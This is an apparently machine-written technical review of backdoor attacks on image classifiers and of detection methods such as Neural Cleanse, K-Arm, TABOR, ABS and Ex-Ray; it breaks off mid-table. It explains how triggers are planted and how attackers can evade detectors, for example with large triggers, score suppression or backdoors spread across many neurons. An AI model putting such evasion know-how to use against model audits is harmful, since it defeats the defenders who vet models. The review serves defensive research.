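# Detecting backdoors in image classifiers: model ablation compared with trigger inversion

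## Backdoored image classifiers and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a few dozen kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the classifier output a class an attacker chose in advance (the target class) when a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in the picture. On ordinary pictures, the classifier works normally. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan". A model trained without a backdoor is a clean model.

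Backdoors are a practical worry because the user of a network is often not the person who trained it. Training takes a lot of computing time, so firms hire an outside provider to do it, or download a trained network from a public repository and adapt it to their own task. They receive a file of weights, often millions of numbers, and cannot tell from reading it how the network will classify a new picture, so they need other methods to detect a backdoor.

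### The BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with little work. Their simplest case used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label (a 7 might become a 1). They then added the copies to the training set and trained an ordinary network on the combined set. The bottom right corner is always dark in normal MNIST images, so a bright pixel never appears there by accident.

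They repeated this for all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. The honestly trained network classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and in some cases slightly lower. When the pixel was present, they failed to output the attacker's chosen digit for at most 0.09% of images. So a buyer who tests the network on held-out images, as a careful buyer normally would, sees nothing wrong.

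In the traffic-sign attack, the trigger was a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the sign. Depending on the picture, the backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, which Gu and colleagues call comparable to the 90.0% of a network without a backdoor. But in the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and someone checking each class separately might well have noticed. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

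The attack success rate, one of two standard measurements in experiments like these, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute it on test images from every class except the target. This is sensible because classifying a picture of a 1 as a 1 is no evidence of a backdoor aimed at 1.

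The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered. The digit attack in *BadNets* works at 10%, but attacks can succeed at much lower rates. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 altered images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, a poisoning rate below 0.01%, and still got attack success rates above 90%. Most researchers use higher rates. *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), found that 1% and 5% were the most common.

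Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, and measuring the poisoning rate requires the training set, so someone who has only the trained network can measure neither. Both rates describe how an experimenter set up a test and help readers judge how hard that test was.

### Kinds of trigger

A patch trigger, like the pixel or the Post-it, overwrites a small part of the picture. If x is the clean image, v the pattern, and m a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

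(1 − m)·x + m·v.

A blended trigger lays the pattern over the picture semi-transparently, replacing m in that formula with λm for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, four fifths of the original shows through. Chen and colleagues blended in a pair of glasses this way, and their attack also worked when people wore real reading glasses.

Other attackers moved away from foreign marks that sit in one place. *UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024), which introduces a detector that makes a network forget a class before searching for a trigger, includes tests on several triggers without such marks. A composite trigger combines ordinary features that the classes already have, so no single feature looks out of place. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a reflection trigger, which is built from a mathematical model of physical reflections and looks like something mirrored in glass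 in front of the scene. A filter trigger changes the colours of the whole picture, for example to a sepia tone. A frequency-domain trigger alters the coarse or fine waves of brightness into which a Fourier transform splits an image, which spreads the change thinly over all the pixels.

Two more kinds of trigger are even harder to picture as a pattern. A warping trigger bends the image slightly. *WaNet* (2021) uses a small, smooth deformation that networks detect very well but people are bad at noticing. An input-specific trigger differs between images. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator to produce a separate trigger for each image, and trained the classifier so that one image's trigger does not work on another.

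This variety matters for detection because most triggers other than patches are not small. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme on the subject run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note that filter triggers break the assumption behind many detectors that a trigger is a compact patch.

Backdoors also differ in which images they affect. In an all-to-one backdoor, the trigger causes images of every class to be classified as one target class. A source-specific backdoor responds only when the trigger appears on an image of a particular class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) distinguishes source-specific backdoors from input-specific triggers, because a source-specific backdoor can use the same fixed pattern on every triggered image.

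To build a source-specific backdoor, Reese and colleagues also put the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, which forced the network to learn the combination of class and pattern. Without these images, the network might learn to assign any image with the trigger to the target class. A detector that searches for one pattern able to move images of all classes to the target class is looking for an all-to-one backdoor, and it may find no such pattern if the backdoor is source-specific. Zhao and colleagues assume an all-to-one backdoor.

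### What the defender has to work with

Most of these detectors are designed for a defender who has the network's weights and some clean images, but neither the training set nor the trigger, so the only evidence of a backdoor is its effect on the weights. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) gives the example of a government agency that buys a trained network without the right to see its training data.

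Detectors differ in how many clean images they assume the defender has. Zhao and colleagues allow a whole test set, or part of the original training set if it is clean, while *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a group of methods that use no images at all. Some detectors also assume access to the model's weights. Guo and colleagues separate white-box defenders, who can inspect weights and internal activity, from black-box defenders, who can only submit images and look at the outputs. Someone who rents a classifier through a web interface cannot use a detector that needs the weights.

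Backdoor detection is easy to confuse with two related tasks. The first is finding poisoned images, either in the training set before training or among the inputs to a deployed classifier. That task judges individual images, whereas a backdoor detector, as the term is used here, gives one verdict on the whole network. The second is repair, which means changing the weights so that the trigger stops working. A defender could in principle skip detection and repair every network they receive, but Reese and colleagues explain that this is unattractive because repair reduces accuracy on clean images to some extent, has no benefit if the network was already clean, and cannot be guaranteed to remove a backdoor completely.

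Detection is also difficult because clean networks can look much like backdoored ones. A badly trained classifier may consistently confuse two classes with no attacker involved. A clean network may also have a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many images into one class and that is found after training, although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, even though the organisers tried to make their networks accurate and resistant to such patterns. Teams had to build filters to remove the false alarms.

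### Error rates and AUC-ROC

To test a detector, researchers have it score a collection of backdoored and clean networks, where a higher score should mean a more suspicious network. Many detectors first score every class, since any class could be the target. The per-class score is often an anomaly index, which measures how far one class lies from the others on whatever property the detector examines. The detector must then combine these into one score per network. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a detector for classifiers built on the image-and-text model CLIP, takes the maximum.

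The detector flags a network as backdoored if its score is above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of backdoored models that it doesn't flag. Accuracy is the share of all models that it classifies correctly.

Suppose three backdoored models score 3.1, 2.4 and 1.2, and three clean ones score 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. The results depend on where the threshold goes:

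| Threshold | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 33% | 83% |
| 1.1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% | 83% |

The thresholds 2 and 1.1 give the same accuracy, but one misses a backdoor and the other flags a clean network. Accuracy also depends on the mix of networks in the test. A detector that labels every network clean is 50% accurate when half the networks have backdoors, and 99% accurate when only one in a hundred does.

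This makes accuracy on its own hard to interpret. Accuracy was the primary measure in the Rayan AI Contest, which gave each detector one minute per network. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), the runner-up team's report, gives 79% for the winner and 78% for the runner-up. Those figures rank the teams but don't show whether the winning detector's errors were mostly missed backdoors or mostly false alarms.

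The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of backdoored models detected against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn backdoored model scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

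In the example there are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The models at 3.1 and 2.4 each beat all three clean models, which makes six correctly ordered pairs. The model at 1.2 beats 1.0 and 0.8 but loses to 1.9. That is eight pairs out of nine, so the AUC is 0.89. (With so few models, a single swapped pair would move it by 0.11.)

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is both its appeal and its main limitation. The IARPA programme originally ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right about which networks had backdoors but gave badly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent a lot of effort on recalibrating and learned to clip their outputs to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme eventually switched to AUC, which measures how well a detector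 separates backdoored networks from clean ones and is unaffected by calibration.

A defender with a single suspicious network does need a threshold, though. If all six scores in the example are halved, the AUC is still 0.89, but a threshold of 2 no longer catches any backdoored model. A detector is usable only if someone can set its threshold before knowing which models are backdoored, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that. This is a good reason to report error rates alongside AUC. Zhao and colleagues compute AUC from the anomaly index and, in their tests on five kinds of trigger, also count errors at a fixed index of 2.

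The detectors compared on these scores fall into five broad families. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the network assign images to a given class; Neural Cleanse is the best-known example. Neuron probing looks for units inside the network that behave oddly. Pruning removes units and measures what changes. Learned detectors are classifiers trained on many networks labelled clean or backdoored. The fifth family is model ablation, which UMA uses.

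## Neural Cleanse and trigger inversion in the image

If a small patch sends any image to the target class, that class is unusually easy to reach. A defender can measure how easy each class is to reach without seeing the patch. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this idea in *Neural Cleanse*, and later papers still use the detector as a baseline.

Suppose a trigger sends images of every class to class t. The smallest change that does this cannot be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is itself such a change. An attacker who wants to escape notice keeps the trigger small, so the smallest change for t is small too. Wang and colleagues then assume that every other class needs a much larger change. They expect networks to behave this way, but nothing guarantees it, and many of the method's later problems come from cases where the assumption fails.

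### Searching for a mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse treats each class t in turn as a possible target. It searches for a mask m and a pattern v that turn a clean image x into (1 − m)·x + m·v, the same formula that describes a patch trigger. The mask has one value per pixel, which applies to all the colour channels. A real patch has only zeros and ones in its mask, but the search also allows values in between, so that an optimiser can change the mask gradually by following the gradient of a loss. The loss is

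ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·v)) + α·|m|,

and the optimiser minimises it over m and v for a set of clean images. Here f is the network's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network confidently outputs t. The L1 norm |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a mask that fully covers a 4×4 square has norm 16. The penalty weight α sets how much the search pays for a larger mask.

If α is too low, the search can return a pattern that covers half the picture. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust α during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the images to t. In effect, α rises while the pattern meets that level and falls when it doesn't. For a ten-class network, this produces ten masks, each about as small as the search could make it.

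This procedure finds a working pattern for nearly every class, whether or not there is a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* tests Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on CLIP. The recovered pattern succeeded on 99.6% of images for a clean network and on 99.3% to 99.5% for four backdoored ones. The pattern's success rate is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, and detection depends entirely on the size of the mask.

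### The anomaly index

To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of the mask norms, compute how far each norm lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is then

|smallest norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. The detector flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask norm is below the median.

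In an invented example, a ten-class network has mask norms of 25, 90, 95, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 103.5. The sorted distances from it are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5 and 78.5, so the MAD is 7.5 and the scaled MAD is about 11.1. The smallest mask is 78.5 below the median, which gives an index of 7.1. The detector flags the network and identifies the class with that mask as the target.

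The ordinary standard deviation would be a worse measure of spread because the outlier inflates it. Here it is about 25, so the smallest mask lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. With ten values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

If the attacker used a larger trigger and the smallest mask had norm 85 instead of 25, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would fall to 1.7 and the detector would miss the backdoor. The cutoff in this example is a norm of about 81. A clean network whose easiest class needed a mask of norm 80, only five units smaller, would get an index of 2.1, and the detector would wrongly flag it.

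Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a greater than 95% probability of being an outlier. This figure is based on a normal distribution, in which less than 5% of values lie that far from the centre on either side. It applies to a single value, but the detector checks every class and reports the smallest mask. If the mask norms were normal and independent, a clean ten-class network would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one class falling below the cutoff.

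The index also needs enough classes to work. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that with two classes it is always 0.67. The median of two norms is their midpoint, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826 whatever the masks look like, and Neural Cleanse labels every two-class network clean.

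### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four with the BadNets attack: one for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs and two for faces. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image, and the poisoning rate was 10% to 20%. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack paper, with triggers that covered 7% of the image and were designed to excite particular neurons.

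All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The index separated the two groups perfectly, but the sample was very small and every backdoor was all-to-one.

For the digits and traffic signs, the search recovered something close to the real trigger, in the right place, with mask norms of 12.0 and 14.7 against a true 16. For the two networks from the earlier attack, the recovered masks were in a different part of the image from the planted ones and had norms of 311 and 574, against 3,481 and 3,598. They still activated the backdoor. A network can respond to a wider range of patterns than the attacker planted, and Neural Cleanse finds the most compact one it can. This is enough to detect a backdoor, but the recovered pattern is a poor guide to what the planted trigger looks like.

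The detector also flagged classes that were not the target. On one face network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target and 23 others. If the norms were normally distributed, about 29 classes would fall below the cutoff by chance, so 23 is not surprising. However, the anomaly index for the clean version of that network stayed below 2, which suggests that the norms are not normally distributed. They can't go below zero, and Wang and colleagues note that their distribution is asymmetric. The extra labels did not make the detector's verdict wrong, since the network was backdoored, but they suggest that it is not good at identifying the target.

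Wang and colleagues also tried to break their own method:

- **Several target classes.** With separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the index became unreliable. The search still recovered the triggers, but so many small masks shift the median and widen the MAD. In the ten-class example, four masks of norm 25 in place of the four smallest would still give an index of 3.8, while five would bring it down to 0.67.
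- **Several triggers for one class.** With nine white squares in different positions, one run found only one of them. Three cycles of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.
- **Source-specific backdoors.** Searching every pair of source and target class separately found such a backdoor in a digit network, but this multiplies the cost by the number of classes.

A full search of the 1,283-class face network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues estimated that some larger networks would take up to 17 days. They noticed that the ranking of the masks settles after about ten iterations, so they stopped there and finished the search only for the 100 most promising classes, plus 100 random classes to estimate the normal spread. This shorter search took 1.3 hours and gave an index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search.

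### K-Arm: deciding which classes to search

Early selection fails when the target class's mask shrinks slowly at first. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) show backdoored networks in which the target's mask was still larger than most others at selection, so the search dropped the target class. Their alternative borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines the gambler has barely tried.

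Each "arm" in K-Arm is one search for a trigger. A network with N classes needs N searches for all-to-one backdoors and N(N − 1) for source-specific ones, or a million in total for 1,000 classes. K-Arm first gives every arm two short turns. In each turn, the optimiser searches for a mask that is smaller than before and still works on 99% of the images, and stops after ten passes through the data if it hasn't found one.

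After that warm-up, K-Arm works on only one arm per turn. With probability 0.3, it picks the arm at random. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest score, which is higher if the mask has shrunk quickly for the time spent on it and if it is small now. Early on, the masks are large and the speed of shrinking dominates the score. Later the shrinking slows down and size dominates. The mask for a clean class often shrinks quickly and then stalls, which lowers its score and leads K-Arm to pick other classes. The random picks also let K-Arm return to a class whose mask shrank slowly at first.

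The search ends when some mask is small enough or time runs out. K-Arm then compares the smallest mask's size with a fixed threshold instead of computing a MAD.

K-Arm's pre-screening, which removes most candidates before the search begins, matters at least as much as the scheduling. Poisoned training images keep the features of their original classes but are labeled as the target class, so the network learns to score the target somewhat higher even on clean images. K-Arm therefore keeps a class as a possible all-to-one target only if its score ranks in the top quarter of classes on at least 65% of the clean images. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this cut the candidates from 1,000 classes to 20.

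K-Arm's other addition is a symmetry check for source-specific backdoors. It also searches for a trigger from the target class back to the source, and favours pairs in which only the forward direction is easy, because a planted trigger usually works in one direction only. Natural features of similar classes will probably work in both. For example, a dog's nose pasted on a cat may change the classification from "cat" to "dog", and a small piece of cat will probably do the reverse.

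Shen and colleagues measured each part on networks from the IARPA programme. These are the results for its second competition round, with patch triggers only:

| Method | Seconds per network | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse with early selection | 3,708 | 0.54 |
| K-Arm | 1,957 | 0.77 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 141 | 0.76 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | 341 | 0.89 |

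The full version of Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per network. Pre-screening accounts for most of the time saved, and the symmetry check accounts for a large part of the accuracy. On 14 ImageNet networks, half of them with all-to-one backdoors, K-Arm with pre-screening separated the two groups without error in 224 seconds per network. Neural Cleanse took about two and a half days.

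Shen and colleagues found that exhaustive search was less accurate than selective search. Their explanation is that Neural Cleanse also optimises hard on clean classes, which produces many small masks that look like triggers.

In each of the first four rounds, K-Arm had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 on the programme's hidden test networks, including those with other kinds of trigger. Reviewing the whole programme, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitions, especially as the networks grew.

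K-Arm uses a fixed cutoff for the mask norm, 300 for the competition networks and 350 for ImageNet. Shen and colleagues tried different cutoffs on 40 networks they already knew to be clean or backdoored, but a defender with one suspicious network has no such collection. The target class also doesn't always have the smallest mask. In samples of 100 backdoored networks per round, it did in 60% to 70% of them after the warm-up and in about 90% at the end, so more searching didn't help in about one in ten.

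An attacker can also train a network to evade pre-screening by suppressing the target class's score on clean images. In a test on ten networks, this reduced K-Arm's detection accuracy to 40%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice.

### Small masks without a backdoor

The main weakness of trigger inversion is that the search also finds universal adversarial perturbations that nobody planted, and the dog's nose is a mild case of this. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, compute such a perturbation for a chosen class by going through a few hundred clean images. Whenever the model does not yet assign an image with the current perturbation to that class, they find the smallest further change that makes it do so and add this change to the perturbation. They repeat this until the perturbation works on a large enough share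 of the images.

A trigger search does almost the same thing. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that such perturbations are found by optimising the same loss as Neural Cleanse. That loss doesn't depend on where a shortcut came from, so if a clean class happens to have a compact perturbation, the search will return it, and its size alone may not distinguish it from a trigger.

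Their clearest example comes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For the class "airplane", which no attacker had targeted, Neural Cleanse recovered a "trigger" that worked almost perfectly and resembled an airplane. The network was arguably behaving correctly when it classified images containing this pattern as airplanes. The search had found a class feature, part of what the network had learned about airplanes from clean images.

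Class features can also hide a real backdoor. Because neural networks have non-convex losses, an optimiser can settle in a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. If the search for the true target class settles on a bulky class feature, it may never reach the small planted patch, and that class's mask then does not stand out from the others. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that Neural Cleanse often gets stuck this way, even on the patch triggers it was designed for. Many unrelated patterns already reach the required success rate, so the success part of the loss does little to move the optimiser towards the planted one.

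How often this happens depends on the network. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 150 CIFAR-10 networks of moderate depth. It flagged 93 of the 100 backdoored networks and none of the 50 clean ones. The researchers attribute the seven misses to class features.

Qiu and colleagues got far worse results with larger architectures. They trained one clean and one backdoored network for each of four architectures on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, using a simple trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both networks in two pairs and neither in the other five. One network of each kind per setting is limited evidence, but the triggers were the sort the method assumes, and the backdoors worked on more than 99% of images. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the search for a trigger is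 harder in deeper networks because they extract more abstract features.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *TABOR* that the optimisation always returns some local optimum, even for a clean network. To steer the search away from false triggers and towards more plausible ones, they add penalties for masks that are too large or scattered, masks that cover the object in the picture, and pixels that the pattern doesn't need. *TABOR* also replaces the L1 norm with a score that combines several of these properties.

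TABOR did much better than Neural Cleanse in the original TABOR paper's tests, where every trigger was a simple shape or symbol in a corner of the image. The advantage largely disappeared in other tests. TABOR detected 92 of Xu and colleagues' 100 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, one fewer than Neural Cleanse. Shen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.81 for TABOR in the first competition round but only 0.55 to 0.59 in the next three, with a huge number of false alarms. Penalties based on what a trigger should look like probably help only when attackers use triggers that look that way.

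### Backdoors without a small mask

A large trigger causes the opposite failure, as in the example where the smallest norm rose from 25 to 85. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on 32×32 traffic-sign images. Once it exceeded 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask recovered for the target class was similar in size to those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2.

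The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect depends on how large the clean classes' masks are. In the 1,283-class face network, clean classes needed large masks, and Neural Cleanse found triggers covering up to 39% of the image. In the ten-class digit network, the limit was 18%. Wang and colleagues argue that large triggers are easier for people to see, which is true at least of white squares.

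Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that spread a faint change over the whole image. A reflection, for example, can leave an image looking natural and still have a large L1 norm. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that such a backdoor can escape detection even when the search reconstructs its trigger, because the mask is too large to count as an anomaly. *UNICORN* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier methods to their assumption that a trigger is a small, static pattern of pixels, and introduces a search that also covers changes outside pixel space. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), composite triggers also cause significant difficulties.

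Input-specific triggers are harder still, because there is no single planted pattern for the search to find. Neural Cleanse and TABOR missed all 15 networks with such triggers in Xu and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the search starting from a random pattern and then mostly adjusting the mask, so that the pattern hardly changes. Their method instead starts from a universal adversarial perturbation and refines it, on the theory that a backdoor makes the perturbation for the target class unusually small. It caught all 15 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 15 clean ones. K-Arm also found the target class in all eight networks with input-specific triggers that Shen and colleagues tried, but it did so through pre-screening, which doesn't involve searching for a pattern.

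Lukas and Kerschbaum score a candidate trigger by comparing two networks, not by mask size. They first repair a copy of the suspicious network by fine-tuning it on a small set of trusted images. Then they search for a pattern that makes the original network assign images to class t while the repaired copy still classifies them correctly. The score is the pattern's success rate on the original minus its success rate on the repaired copy. An airplane-like pattern should fool both networks and score low, while a planted trigger should fool only the original.

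This method beat Neural Cleanse at every poisoning rate tested with patch triggers. Across six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76, which is better than chance but too low to rely on for a single network. On ImageNet, its AUC was 0.95 or higher for four of the six attacks, including reflections, although the patch experiments used only three ImageNet networks per setting. The AUC was 0.63 for a warping trigger and 0.55 for an attack that used an adversarial perturbation as its planted trigger.

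## Detection by stimulating, comparing and pruning neurons

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger using only the pixels and the output, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's pattern from others that also work. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran it on a network whose trigger was a yellow rectangle and whose target class was "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, it recovered the rectangle about 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%. A defender who has the weights can also examine the activity of the neurons between the pixels and the output. Some of these neurons must respond to any trigger that changes the output, whatever the trigger's size in the image.

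### ABS: raising one neuron at a time

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) runs the network on a clean image and records every neuron's activation, the number it passes to the next layer. It then picks one neuron, holds the others in that layer at their recorded values, and varies the chosen activation over a wide range while computing the score of every class. In Liu and colleagues' example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image. Raising it to around 70, as the trigger does, makes the score for "car" jump from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the network's answer.

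ABS needs only one clean image per class for this step. An ordinary class occupies a limited region of activation space, because an image needs the right combination of features to belong to it, but a backdoor's target class must be reachable from anywhere in that space, since the trigger works on any image. Raising the activation of a neuron that carries the backdoor should therefore produce the same jump from any starting image.

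In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged, each of these curves consists of straight segments. ABS could in principle compute the curves exactly, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact version took hours on complex networks. Liu and colleagues therefore sample the curves, taking extra samples wherever three neighbouring points don't lie on a line.

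Many neurons raise the output for some class when stimulated, so ABS has to rank them. For each neuron and class, it takes the smallest rise over all the images from other classes, because a backdoor should work on every image. The neuron's score is the difference between its largest and second-largest values across classes. For example, a neuron that raises "car" by 9 and "truck" by 8 scores 1, and probably represents something both classes share, such as wheels. A neuron that raises "car" by 9 and the next highest class by 2 scores 7.

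ABS then inverts a trigger for each of the ten highest-scoring neurons. The optimiser searches for a small mask and pattern that raise the chosen neuron's activation while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. This is often impossible for a neuron that represents a class feature, because any pattern that activates it also activates related neurons. For filter triggers, ABS searches for a simple transformation of the whole image instead of a mask and pattern.

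The verdict depends on how often the recovered pattern works on clean images that the search did not use. Unlike in Neural Cleanse, this success rate is informative, because the search limits the pattern's size and must work through a single neuron.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks and grouped the results by architecture and trigger. In all but one group of backdoored networks, the recovered patterns worked on at least 90% of images. The exception was a traffic-sign detector with a bomb trigger, at 77%, but the best pattern for its clean counterpart worked on only 5%. The gap between backdoored and clean networks was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best pattern for a clean network worked on 80% of images. That pattern looked like antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some clean networks rely on them so heavily that they classify another animal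 as a deer if antlers are pasted onto it.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues compare ABS with Neural Cleanse. For patches and other pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, they give "detection" figures of 98% to 100% for ABS, against 60% to 73% for Neural Cleanse with the full training set and 7% to 27% with one image per class. But the ABS figure is the average success rate of the recovered triggers, while the Neural Cleanse figure is the share of networks for which it flagged the true target. Neither figure counts false alarms. ABS probably did do better, but the gap doesn't show by how much, because the two figures measure different things.

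ABS is much faster than Neural Cleanse when there are many classes, because it doesn't need a separate search for each one. On a deep traffic-sign network with 43 classes, ABS took 1,580 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 50,400. On a face network with 2,622 classes, ABS took about five hours, and Neural Cleanse hadn't finished after 96 hours.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public repository without knowing whether any had a backdoor. For one age classifier, a recovered pattern sent 88% of test images to the group aged 25 to 32. The next highest figure among the 15 age classifiers was 57%. The researchers call the network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". It is hard to conclude much more without knowing how it was trained.

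### When one neuron is not enough

ABS can work even if several neurons carry the backdoor. Liu and colleagues found between two and eight compromised neurons per network on average, and a trigger inverted from any one of them worked. But ABS assumes that raising a single neuron's activation is enough to expose the backdoor. This assumption fails if several neurons have to rise together and each has little effect alone. ABS can be extended to groups of neurons, but the number of groups grows very quickly, and a layer of 1,000 neurons already has almost 500,000 pairs.

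To test how easily an attacker could exploit this, Liu and colleagues trained networks with three different penalties meant to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected all of these networks, but it had to invert triggers for the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. They stopped strengthening the penalties once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 3%, so an attacker willing to accept a larger drop might be better able to evade ABS.

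ABS also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. For source-specific backdoors, it needs more clean images and produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested only two filters, and they warn that more complex image transformations could defeat ABS.

### Ex-Ray: comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

The antlers are a false alarm that a person would recognise at once, but most inverted patterns look like noise. Ex-Ray (2022) automates that judgement. It takes a trigger that another scanner has inverted and checks whether the trigger's features are the ones that naturally separate the two classes involved. Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, make the comparison inside the network, on the feature maps of a late layer. (A feature map records where in the image one learned feature appears.)

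Let a be an image of the source class V and b an image of the target class T. Let g be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h the part after it. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M over the feature maps such that

h(M·g(a) + (1 − M)·g(b)) = V and h((1 − M)·g(a) + M·g(b)) = T.

The first condition means that the marked feature maps from a are enough to produce the answer V, even when all the other feature maps come from b. The second is the same with the roles reversed. So M marks the features that, when swapped between a and b, also swap the two answers. As in Neural Cleanse, the search allows mask values between 0 and 1.

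Ex-Ray computes one mask from clean images of V and clean images of T, which captures the natural differences between the two classes, and another from images of V with and without the inverted trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap by more than 80% of the smaller one, or if each mask, applied to the other's pair of image sets, swaps the network's answers on more than 80% of the images. If every inverted trigger is natural by this test, Ex-Ray classifies the network as clean.

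Liu and colleagues rejected a simpler method that only identifies which features of T turn an image of V into T, because a pattern can also work by suppressing the features of V. For example, if a patch hides a cat's distinguishing features, the network may classify the image as a dog even though the patch contains no dog features. The simpler method would then find little in common between the patch and dogs and wrongly report a backdoor.

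One of their examples is a composite backdoor in a face-recognition network. The network labels a picture of George H. W. Bush as "George W. Bush" when Barbara Bush is also in it. The patterns inverted from this network and from a clean one are equally hard to interpret by eye. In the feature maps, however, the clean network's pattern uses only features that already distinguish the two men, while the backdoored network's pattern uses quite different features.

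Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse and K-Arm and tested the combinations on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks in each comparison:

| Scanner and attack | Backdoored models caught, alone → with Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, alone → with Ex-Ray | Accuracy, alone → with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, composite | 7 → 14 | 3 → 4 | 60% → 75% |
| Neural Cleanse, reflection | 5 → 10 | 5 → 3 | 50% → 68% |
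| K-Arm, composite | 3 → 16 | 1 → 6 | 55% → 75% |
| K-Arm, reflection | 18 → 16 | 15 → 7 | 58% → 73% |

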